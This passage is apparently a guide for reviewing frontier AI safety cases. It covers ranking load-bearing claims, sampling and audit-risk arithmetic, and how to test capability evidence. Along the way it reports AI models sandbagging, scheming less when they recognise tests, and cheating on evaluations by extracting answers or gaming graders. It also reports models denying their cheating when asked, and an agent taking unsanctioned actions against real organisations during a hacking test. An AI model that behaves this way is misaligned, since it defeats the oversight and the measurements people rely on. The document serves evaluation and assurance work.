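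Reviewers should also move a claim up the list if it is novel, because their estimate of the doubt is less reliable. One of RobotCorp's controls would search the agent's whole history of contributions for attacks built up over several harmless-looking changes. The team found no standard precedent for it, so nobody could say from experience how well it should work. A reviewer could give a claim like this a pessimistic estimate as well as a best guess, and move it up if the pessimistic estimate would put it near the top.

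### Claims that often turn out to be load-bearing

Five claims come up repeatedly in AI safety cases, and a reviewer should look for each of them on the redrawn page. They may be among the side-claims the developer didn't write down.

One load-bearing claim, which also appears in the inability sketch by Buhl and colleagues, is that the tests drew out the model's full ability. This can be wrong if the testers used poor prompts or tools, or if the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Barrett and colleagues included underestimated capabilities in their 2025 checklist of doubts, and advised developers to lower their confidence in a test if similar tests have missed abilities before. The claim becomes more important as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results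 approach the danger threshold. If a model scores far below the threshold, the testers can miss quite a lot of its ability without changing the conclusion.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside its models for signs of this recognition and found them in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often. Recognising the tests therefore seems to have caused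 some of the good behaviour in them.

Vishwarupe and his co-authors give a made-up example of how test results can understate scheming. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If being in a test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Such suppression doesn't affect a claim that the model can do something, because the testers saw it happen, but it may undermine a claim that the model rarely does something.

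The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are in a test. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that other researchers found the effect varied in size and even direction between models. A reviewer therefore can't safely assume that a reassuring result from one model applies to another.

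The developer may also have tested a different system from the one it deploys. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues rated this a high-severity doubt because tools, memory and accumulated context might give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked. They tied their claim about code checks to a particular model version, set of permissions and scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. After any change, the agent could only propose code until the new configuration passed its tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice. The product's safety case would then describe an earlier version of the system.

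Safety cases also commonly claim that the developer has listed every route to harm, which matters for the same reason as an offshore operator's list of hazards. The RobotCorp team checked its list against British government guidance on human insiders, since a scheming AI is a bit like a disloyal employee. It found it had not considered the agent influencing staff or helping a malicious employee improve their skills. The team had also left misuse to a separate safety case, so it had not examined an agent that helps an outsider get into the company's systems. In the review of DeepMind's case, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out their own routes to harm and compare them with the developer's. Even an hour of this before opening the developer's list would be worthwhile.

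Finally, the developer may test a proxy, an easier or safer task that stands in for the real danger. The AI Security Institute's template uses a set of hacking puzzles as a proxy for an attack on something like a power grid. If a model can't solve the puzzles, the developer concludes that it couldn't carry out the attack. But an attacker might need skills that the puzzles don't measure, or might be able to skip the step that the model finds hard. The RobotCorp team had similar doubts about the tests it inherited from DeepMind. The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than real work, and the tests of situational awareness may instead have measured how well the model acts on its own. Lee and colleagues explain that developers often have to use proxies because they have no stable standard of correct behaviour to measure a model against.

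Which of these claims matters most depends on the argument. The RobotCorp team considered the possibility that the agent recognized tests a serious threat to its inability argument but irrelevant to its other two, since a physical limit on a robot's arm works regardless of what the agent believed during testing. In a case made up entirely of test results, the same doubt could undermine the whole case, because all the results could depend on the assumption that the agent didn't recognize the tests.

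### Asking for the developer's own ranking

The reviewer should also ask the developer which parts of the case it considers weakest, but should finish the first ranking before reading the answer. Barrett and colleagues recommend both in their lessons from the DeepMind review. Ranking first, like using nuclear inspectors' lists of expectations, is meant to keep the reviewer from missing whatever the developer missed. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that reviewers assess the case separately before discussing it.

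The developer's ranking is still valuable because its staff know things the reviewer can't see from outside, such as which test they had to rerun three times and which expert disagreed with the threshold. The reviewer can ask for the ranking on the first day, so it is ready when needed, but leave it unopened until the redrawn page is finished.

Comparing the two rankings is most useful where they disagree. If the reviewer ranks a claim near the top and the developer ranks it near the bottom, either the developer has evidence that it left out of the case or it hasn't noticed how much depends on the claim. A short conversation will often show which. If the developer is worried about a claim that the reviewer had dismissed, the reviewer has probably misunderstood part of the system. If the developer has no ranking, it may never have asked which of its claims matter most, and if so the reviewer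 should trust its internal checks less.

The developer's ranking should add claims to the reviewer's list but not remove any. Otherwise the developer would be choosing its own sample.

### The objection that AI safety cases are too loose to analyse

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases have borrowed the name of an established method without much of its substance. In other industries, a company identifies hazards while it designs the system, removes or reduces each one, and records what it did in a hazard log, which it keeps up to date until the system is retired. AI developers mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found no serious problem. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because planes don't crash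 in tests.

They also found gaps in the arguments. The cyber safety case template that the AI Security Institute helped to write links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

Load-bearing claims are hard to find when the developer never wrote out the argument, because a reviewer who redraws it is inventing it. Crossing out claims then reveals only the connections the reviewer put in, and the developer can reply that it never relied on them.

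A reviewer can still analyse a claim with missing steps by adding them. Barrett and colleagues did this in 2025 with the claim that Feakins and his co-authors later criticised, expanding it into an argument about taking a model offline within seven days, although they had to make up the details. A reviewer can mark every addition in a different colour, then send the page to the developer and ask whether this is its argument. If the developer agrees, it has taken responsibility for the added steps. If it disagrees, it has to supply the argument that the safety case should have contained.

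Some loose cases are also easy to analyse. If a developer offers little except test results, the case depends almost entirely on whether the tests were good enough, so the reviewer can start there.

A missing list of hazards is harder to fix. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument that takes each hazard and describes the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A reviewer can turn this into a grid with a row for each route to harm and a column for each stage, and ask the developer to fill it in. Empty boxes show where the developer has no controls, and if a row contains only test results, the developer is relying on testing alone for that route.

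If the gaps are too large, the reviewer can return the case and ask for the missing material before going further. Barrett's team said it could have done this in the DeepMind review if it had been in closer contact with the company. If the release date is fixed, a second version may not arrive in time. The reviewer should then report the missing argument as a finding and rank the claim that the case covers all routes to harm at or near the top, because the developer has given no reason to believe it.

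## How many claims to examine and how deeply

A ranked list shows a reviewer where to start, but not how many claims to test or how long to spend on each. Both depend largely on whether the reviewer is looking for a fault present throughout the safety case or in only one place.

### The chance of finding a weakness

If a developer's staff gave the model too few attempts at every test of dangerous capabilities, that is a general weakness, because it affects every claim that rests on those tests. The flaw is isolated if the only problem is that one test's scoring script marks some correct answers as wrong.

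Let p be the share of claims with the weakness. The reviewer picks n claims at random and, for now, always spots the weakness where it is present. Each pick misses it with probability 1 − p, so all n picks miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore about:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Claims affected | 1 sample | 3 samples | 4 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
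| Half | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| A tenth | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| One claim out of 40 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The formula is slightly pessimistic for a small safety case, because a reviewer wouldn't pick the same claim twice. The last row is the number of samples divided by 40.

The top row gives reasonable support for the nuclear inspectors' rule of three or four samples. If half the claims share a weakness, a fourth sample raises the chance of finding it by six percentage points and a fifth by only three. The rule doesn't work when only one of 40 claims is flawed, as in the bottom row. Four random samples would find the flaw one time in ten, and the reviewer would need 20 for an even chance.

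Few reviewers have time to examine 20 claims in depth, so to find an isolated flaw they have to choose carefully which ones to test. Suppose one of 40 claims is flawed, the reviewer's ranking has a 70% chance of placing it in the top ten, and the reviewer tests four of those ten. The chance of finding the flaw is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, nearly three times the chance from picking four claims at random. If the ranking were no better than random, the top ten would contain the flaw only a quarter of the time, and the chance of finding it would be 0.10.

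### What a clean sample supports

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 safety cases, 300 have a weakness that affects half their claims, and the other 700 are sound. A reviewer samples four claims at random from each case. All 700 sound cases come out clean, as do about 19 of the weak ones (300 × 0.5^4). A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a case has the weakness from 0.3 to 19/719, or about 0.03.

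If each of the 300 faulty cases instead has one flawed claim out of 40, 270 of them come out clean. The probability of a flaw after a clean result is then 270/970, or about 0.28, so the reviewer has learned almost nothing about isolated flaws from the same amount of work. Choosing claims by the ranking described above would lower the probability slightly, to about 0.24.

The starting figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on it. A reviewer might base the figure on the developer's earlier safety cases, though most developers have few.

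Dallas presumes that a weakness, once found, is unlikely to be isolated. By the same arithmetic, this presumption is weaker when the reviewer picked the claims most likely to be flawed than when the reviewer sampled at random. Suppose the reviewer initially thought a general weakness and an isolated flaw equally likely, then found exactly one faulty claim in a random sample of four. A general weakness affecting half the claims would produce that result 25% of the time and an isolated flaw 10% of the time, so the odds are five to two that the weakness is general. If the reviewer had targeted the four claims, an isolated flaw would produce the result 28% of the time, and the odds would be about even. In both cases, Dallas's advice to check further claims for the same weakness is sound.

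### Shallow checks

All these figures assume that a reviewer who examines a flawed claim notices the flaw. Suppose a reviewer who makes only a shallow check, such as reading a test summary, notices it 20% of the time. Four shallow checks then have a 34% chance of finding a weakness that affects half the claims, instead of 94%. If they find nothing, the probability of that weakness falls only from 0.3 to about 0.22, and the probability of an isolated flaw hardly changes.

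Shallow checks are quicker, so a fair comparison has to allow for more of them. If each takes a quarter of the time, the reviewer can do 16 instead of four:

| | Four deep checks | 16 shallow checks that catch 20% of flaws | 16 shallow checks that catch 50% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in half the claims | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| One flaw among 40 claims | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

So Dallas's rule to cut the number of samples rather than their depth is right when a quick look misses most flaws, but wrong when it catches half of them.

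But there is another reason to prefer depth. The table assumes that each check is a new chance to notice a problem, which often isn't true. If the test summaries never mention how many attempts the model had, a reviewer who reads all 40 will still miss the problem. Financial auditors call this nonsampling risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still fail to detect a misstatement.

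The PCAOB's *AS 2301* ranks ways of testing a company's internal controls by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the relevant documents, and having the auditor carry out the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. A reviewer of an AI safety case could use the same ranking to decide what counts as a deep check, so that rerunning a capability test would qualify but an interview about it would not.

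### The audit risk model

So far the number of samples has depended only on the fault. It should also depend on who has already looked for it. Financial auditors have a simple model for this:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a serious misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines three related risks. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to serious misstatement before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

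The auditor decides how much audit risk is acceptable, estimates the first two factors and solves for the third. Suppose the acceptable audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is at its maximum of 100%, and the company's checks catch serious errors about half the time. The auditor can then afford a detection risk of:

0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10

By the earlier formula, a reviewer worried about a weakness in half the claims would need four deep samples to bring the chance of missing it below the limit of 0.10. If the company had no working checks, the limit would be 0.05 and the reviewer would need five samples. If its checks caught 90% of errors, the limit would be 0.5 and one sample would be enough.

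The most useful part of the audit risk model for AI safety cases is its default for control risk. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor without enough evidence that a company's checks work must set control risk at the maximum. A reviewer should treat a developer's internal safety review the same way and give it no credit until someone has looked at what it caught.

Several audit sampling rules also suit safety cases. Auditors examine every item whose failure would be unacceptable on its own and sample only from the rest, which is a good way to treat load-bearing claims. If an auditor testing a control can't carry out the planned check or a suitable alternative on an item, the auditor ordinarily counts that item as a failure. Under the same rule, a developer would gain nothing by losing the records behind a sampled claim.

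Auditors also have a way to find omissions. To find unrecorded sales, they start from the shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. A reviewer could start from the developer's incident reports or red-team findings, pick some at random and check whether the safety case deals with each one.

Statistical sampling works best on large sets of similar records, and claims in a safety case often rest on such records. The PCAOB gives an example in which the auditor will tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items. That is reasonable support for a true rate below 5%, because if the rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would have no failures only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). If a developer claims that staff review every flagged conversation within a day, a reviewer could draw 60 flagged conversations and check the times. But supporting a rate below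 one in 1,000 this way would take about 3,000 records with no failures, so the method is of little use for claims about very rare failures.

Multiplying the risks works badly for safety cases. It treats the risks as independent, but a developer's internal reviewers and an outside reviewer may both rely on the same misleading capability tests. There is also no record from which to estimate how often a developer's internal review works. The 5% is only an illustration from accounting, where an auditor can add up the errors in dollars and compare the total with a tolerable amount. Nobody has an equivalent for errors in a safety argument. The PCAOB says the model isn't meant to capture every factor. A reviewer can use the model to decide whether to do more or less work, but shouldn't publish the number it produces.

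### Dividing ten days between claims

In the two-leg example, the argument fails if the shared assumption is false (probability 0.05) or if the capability leg (0.2) and the safeguards leg (0.1) both fail, so its total probability of failure is 0.069. Suppose the reviewer has ten working days for testing. Halving the doubt about either leg would take two days. The shared assumption, that tests show how the model really behaves, is much harder to check, so halving the doubt about it would take eight days.

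| Claims tested | Days | Remaining chance that the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.069 |
| One leg | 2 | 0.060 |
| Both legs | 4 | 0.055 |
| The shared assumption | 8 | 0.045 |
| The shared assumption and one leg | 10 | 0.035 |

Testing one leg removes nearly 0.005 of doubt per day, compared with about 0.003 for the shared assumption. A reviewer who always chose the test that removed the most doubt per day would test both legs first and, by day five, have too few days left to test the shared assumption.

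Spending the other six days on the legs wouldn't help much either, because the total would still be 0.05 even if the reviewer could eliminate all doubt about both. Testing the shared assumption and one leg gives the lowest total. The reviewer should therefore compare whole plans for the time available instead of picking the best next step.

These totals assume that each claim survives its test, but a test can reduce doubt only if the claim could fail it. If the tests never reject a true claim, the figures imply about an 11% chance that the capability leg fails its test, 5% for the safeguards leg and under 3% for the shared assumption. These chances help to choose between the legs, because halving the doubt about either has the same effect on the total, but the capability test is about twice as likely to uncover a problem.

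It is also a reason to do the capability test first. If that leg fails on day two, the developer is relying on safeguards alone, and the chance that the argument fails rises to 0.145. Two days on the safeguards leg would then cut that chance to about 0.10, while eight days on the shared assumption would cut it only to about 0.12. The reviewer should change the plan, and might reasonably stop and tell the developer.

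The day counts are invented, and a real reviewer would also have to guess them. Testing the shared assumption is still a fairly safe choice. If it took all ten days and left no time to test a leg, the total would be 0.045, which is lower than the total from testing both legs.

### Random and undisclosed choices

The detection formula works for honest mistakes because where they occur doesn't depend on which claims the reviewer will sample. But a developer that can predict the sample may neglect the other claims. Even an honest developer might do this if it is short of staff before a release. Developers could predict the sample using public lists of the claims that safety cases often depend on.

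Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes these as models of an inspector with limited resources and an operator who may gain by breaking the rules. In quality control, by contrast, faults occur at random and no one is trying to evade the inspector.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the simplest version of the game. An inspector chooses whether to inspect, and an inspectee chooses whether to break a rule. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee obeys, and inspecting becomes a waste of effort. If the inspector stops, the inspectee once again gains by breaking the rule. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, and the inspector inspects at a rate equal to the gain from breaking the rule divided by the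 penalty for being caught.

Suppose a developer saves a week by skipping the validation of one test, but a reviewer who discovers this will delay the release by five weeks. The developer breaks even if the chance of inspection is one in five. If the reviewer picks four of 40 claims at random, each has only a one in ten chance of inspection. The developer would then expect to lose half a week to delays, so skipping the validation would still save half a week on average.

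If the reviewer instead picks four of the ten most important claims at random, each has a 40% chance of inspection. The expected loss is now two weeks, which is more than the developer saves by skipping the work. Depth matters too, because an inspection may miss a violation, as in a version of the game that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes. If the reviewer would notice the skipped validation half the time, the expected loss falls to one week and the developer breaks even again.

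The draw works only if the developer can't act on the result. The reviewer should ask for the documents behind all ten claims and reveal the four only after the documents arrive. When the topic can't be secret, such as whether the tests brought out the model's full ability, the reviewer can still conceal the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors run tests in environments the company can neither see nor influence, to prevent "teaching to the test".

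The reviewer can announce the method, though, and probably should. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that an inspector can gain by committing publicly to a strategy. A developer that knows about the lottery has a reason to prepare all ten claims properly.

A similar problem arises over several releases. If a government institute has the resources for only one deep review across a developer's next four models and uses it on the first, the developer knows that nobody will look closely at the other three. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a game of this kind. If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from getting away with it, the inspector should inspect each of the first three periods with an overall probability of 20% and the last with 40%. If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the inspected party will obey the rules for as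 long as an inspection remains, but not afterwards. The institute would therefore do well to reserve at least a small check for later models.

The PCAOB requires financial auditors to vary their tests unpredictably from year to year. It suggests testing accounts that the risk ranking would skip, changing the timing of tests or arriving unannounced. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), the PCAOB also planned to make its own inspections of audit firms less predictable by choosing more audits at random and looking at areas it had often passed over.

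These games assume a developer that calculates its odds, and there is no good evidence on how often AI companies do. A random pick is useful even if they never do, because it is the only part of the sample that doesn't depend on the reviewer's ranking. If a claim from the bottom of the list turns out to be weak and important, the ranking was wrong and the reviewer should revise it. One such pick is enough in a short review, because a second would take time from a claim the reviewer already has reason to doubt.

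### Reviews of two days, two weeks and three months

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and typically takes a few weeks, so a two-day review falls short of even that level. The second takes months and includes repeating a sample of the company's own tests, but it still can't detect problems in systems or processes that the auditor didn't sample.

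The choices below are for a team of two with about 4, 20 or 130 working days in total. They assume the developer answers questions. Barrett and colleagues had only limited contact with Google DeepMind when they reviewed its safety case, and a team in that position should plan to test fewer claims.

| | Two days | Two weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the load-bearing claims | Half the time | Three or four working days | Two weeks, repeated when the case changes |
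| Deep checks | One leg, or existing evidence on the shared assumption | The shared assumption and one leg | Every shared assumption and every leg |
| Random or undisclosed choices | None, but reveal the chosen claim only after the documents arrive | One claim drawn from the rest of the top ten | Four drawn from the rest of the top ten, and one or two from the bottom of the list |
| Shallow checks | Whether evidence exists for each top claim | Whether that evidence matches the model and version for release | The same for all claims, plus random samples of 60 from large sets of records |
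| Report as untested | Nearly everything, with the shared assumption first | The other leg and most lower-ranked claims | Lower-ranked claims outside the sample |

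## Testing a selected claim down to its evidence

Suppose a reviewer has picked the claim that a new model can't give a novice serious help in breaking into a company's computer network. As evidence, the developer reports that the model solved 11 of 50 hacking puzzles, or 22%. Outside experts advised that a model able to solve 40% of them might be dangerous. To take a deep slice, the reviewer traces the 22% to the records behind it, then checks that the model in those records is the one customers will get. The example is invented, but testers have found the kinds of faults these checks look for in real evaluations.

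### From the claim to the released model

The reviewer needs something from the developer at every level and should ask for all of it on the first day. Testers usually limit how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model may read and write during a task, and this limit is an important part of the set-up.

| Level | What to request | What to check | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Definitions of "novice" and "serious help" | Whether they cover a patient novice with ordinary tools | The developer wrote the definitions after seeing the scores |
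| Threshold | The experts' advice, with its date | Why they chose 40%, and who disagreed | A round number with no reasoning behind it |
| Choice of test | The puzzles and the reasons for using them | Which parts of a real attack they leave out, and whether the answers are online | "Everyone uses this benchmark" |
| Set-up | Prompts, tools, token limit, number of attempts and active safeguards | Whether a determined user could get more out of the model | One attempt at default settings |
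| Transcripts | Complete logs of every run, including discarded ones | Whether the failures and successes are real | A selection of logs, or summaries |
| Scoring | The grading code, the rules and the result of each run | Whether they produce the reported figure | No rule for runs in which the model cheated |
| Released version | Identifiers and dates for the tested and released models, with a list of changes | Whether any change could have added ability | "It's essentially the same model" |

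The wording of a claim determines what would refute it. In its template for inability arguments, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes each risk by its attacker, method and target. It argues that a developer needs to consider only the easiest harmful tasks, because a model that can't do those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, provided the developer has found the easiest tasks. A reviewer could check that by spending half an hour trying to think of an easier one.

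The puzzles also measure something slightly different from the claim, which is about a novice using the model, because the model solves them alone. A model that gets stuck on the last step of every puzzle would score zero, but might still help a novice through most of the steps. Similarly, AISI compares models with PhD-level experts at generating laboratory protocols, which tests the quality of the instructions better than it tests whether a beginner could follow them. Experiments with real novices would measure the help directly, and AISI's template allows for them, but few reviewers would have time to run one.

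The last level is easy to forget because it isn't part of the test itself. AISI received two successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A safety case that relied on tests of the older version could have been out of date before anyone read it. Models can also change after release, and OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation notes that scores for live models may differ from those published at launch.

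Which version of a model to test depends on the claim. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, while a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, did so in 93%. For a claim about how the released model behaves, the helpful-only results would be badly misleading. For a claim about what a model can do, the helpful-only version is often the better choice, because the released model may refuse tasks it is able to do. An attacker who got past those refusals could use abilities that a test of the released model had missed.

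### Six kinds of check, in order of cost

**The reviewer can ask for the underlying data.** This takes the reviewer a few minutes, though the developer may need days to reply. Published reports are a poor substitute. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a published reporting standard and found that they tended to leave out example questions and detailed test conditions. A reviewer needs both to judge a 22% score.

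**A reviewer can recompute a reported figure**, which should take a few hours with the logs and grading code. The reviewer should first run the developer's original code to see whether it produces 11 out of 50, and only then try other rules. The order matters because, as *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains, grading errors tend to produce plausible numbers instead of crashes. Running new grading code on an old log is also a new measurement, which is correct only if the new code reads the log properly. Some graders also replay the right answer in the model's environment, so the log can mix the grader's actions with the model's.

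The choice of scoring rule can change a result more than an arithmetic error would. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, which is its usual rule, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A developer could honestly have reported any of them, so the reviewer should ask for the result under each rule.

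In a hacking test, the usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures may hide the danger. A run should count as a failure if the model copies the answer from a website, because it has shown no skill. But a model that breaks into the grading system to steal the answer has shown some ability to hack, even though it failed the puzzle.

**By reading a random set of transcripts**, a reviewer can learn in an afternoon or two whether the failures were real. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which models act as airline customer service agents, and found that 25 of its 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities, such as a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy. The main score, the share of tasks that a model got right in all five attempts, averaged 20.8% across 13 models on the original test and 40.0% once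 the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

They looked first at tasks that nearly every model failed and tasks that better models failed more often than worse ones. A reviewer with little time could start with the same kinds of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also cite two scoring faults that had hidden 16% of one Claude model's performance and 17% of another's, on separate benchmarks.

Similar errors occur in other tests. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and concludes that graders wrongly fail runs often enough to matter. The auditors did not look at runs marked as passes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found problems including refusals and faulty tools. AISI once set a model a hacking task that a configuration error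 had made impossible, so failing it would not have shown that the model lacked the skill.

For an inability claim, the reviewer should read more failures than successes, because a success wrongly marked as a failure makes the model look safer than it is. For a claim that safeguards blocked every attack, the reviewer should read the runs marked as blocked.

Reading a random sample of transcripts works well for finding common problems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. At a rate of 10%, a reviewer who reads 30 random transcripts has a 96% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.9^30). At 1%, the chance is only 26%, and the reviewer would need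 to read about 300 transcripts to reach 95%.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, makes the same point about spot checks and recommends using AI tools to search all the logs. When it searched logs from its own past evaluations this way, it found models that had obtained leaked solutions or gamed the grader. People checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge can also be wrong, but argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the original task. The reviewer should still read a sample of both flagged and unflagged logs.

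**Reviewers can interview the staff who ran the test.** Interviews are more useful after the reviewer has read some transcripts and can ask about particular runs. The reviewer can ask which runs the team discarded and why, whether anyone saw the scores before the experts settled on 40%, and what the team would have tried with another week. Interviews take more effort than reading logs and produce weaker evidence, but the answer to the last question often suggests what to rerun.

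**Reviewers can rerun the test with more effort or better tools.** Testers call this elicitation, which AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes as a range of ways to improve a trained model's performance, from careful prompts to external tools. The simplest way is to let the model work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the estimated length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14.

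The reviewer can often tell that a token limit was too low without running anything. AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long tasks. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only for hacking and software tasks. But if the hardest puzzles take an expert a full day and the developer stopped every run at two million tokens, the model probably had too few tokens to solve them.

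A reviewer can save money by first repeating the runs that hit the limit. McFadyen and colleagues used three simple techniques: larger budgets, automatic summaries that let the model continue after filling its working memory, and repeated attempts at submitting an answer. Allowing repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks where they studied it. They intended the techniques to establish a lower bound on what a model can do, so a reviewer who copies them still won't find the model's maximum capability.

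The reviewer can stop when more tokens no longer improve the score. On a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also make a score level off, so the reviewer should check for those before concluding that the model can do no better.

**Reviewers can run a new test of their own design.** This check takes the most work and is the only one that doesn't rely on the developer's choice of what to measure. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures. In a short review, a team could write five or ten new puzzles of the same kind, which would at least show whether the model had memorised published answers. A full test would need a review of several months.

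Testing a capable model also creates risks. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A small auditor without a security team shouldn't run this kind of test on its own systems.

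In the example, the checks might change the developer's figure like this:

| Check | What the reviewer finds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the figure | The code produces the reported result | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Reading the successes | The model copied one answer from a website | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Reading the failures | The grader rejected two correct answers | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Reading the failures | Five puzzles were impossible to solve | 12 of 45 (27%) |
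| Rerunning failures with ten times the tokens | The model solves seven more | 19 of 45 (42%) |

The claim passes every check except the rerun. The developer could reply that the experts chose 40% with a single attempt at the original token limit in mind, and that retrying only the failures raises the score. Both points are fair, but the claim still fails because a real attacker can also try again. The points do give the reviewer a reason to go back to the experts and ask what they assumed when they set the threshold.

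### When the developer offers only its word

During these checks, the reviewer will hear many statements without supporting documents. Dallas's grounds for accepting an unsupported assurance should be somewhat stricter for AI. A nuclear company may have lost the records of an experiment from decades ago, but an AI developer that ran a test last month should still have the logs. If it can't produce them, the reviewer should ask why before considering the assurance.

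If an engineer says that the team also tried the puzzles in Spanish and saw no difference, the reviewer can accept this and move on, because the safety case doesn't depend on it. If the engineer who set the token limit says it was two million, that is a simple fact, which the reviewer can accept provisionally and then confirm from a log. "We got everything out of the model that it can do" is an opinion on a central matter. It fails Dallas's test however competent the speaker is, so the reviewer should ask for the results of the team's attempts to improve the score.

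Dallas also allows reviewers to accept assurances that earlier regulatory work has confirmed. For AI, they should do so only if that work covered the same model version with the same tools. The reviewer should write down each accepted assurance with the speaker's name and the model version, and send it to the developer for confirmation.

METR similarly gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that its results weren't misleading. METR also received updated answers to key questions for GPT-5.6 Sol. A written answer can be wrong, but it is harder to forget or reinterpret than a remark in a meeting, and later reviewers can check it. Claims about internal monitoring deserve particular caution because oversight that works today may weaken as models become more capable, a risk AISI examined in a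 May 2026 report.

A model's own account of its behaviour provides little assurance. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### How much a result supports the claim

A result supports a claim only if the reviewer would be less likely to see it if the claim were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

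likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if the claim is false

Say the reviewer initially gives the inability claim an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of four to one. A model that lacks the ability would score low 95% of the time, but because the developer allowed only one short attempt at each puzzle, even a dangerous model would score low 60% of the time. A low score therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. This raises them to about 6.3 to one, or 86%, so the test has added little.

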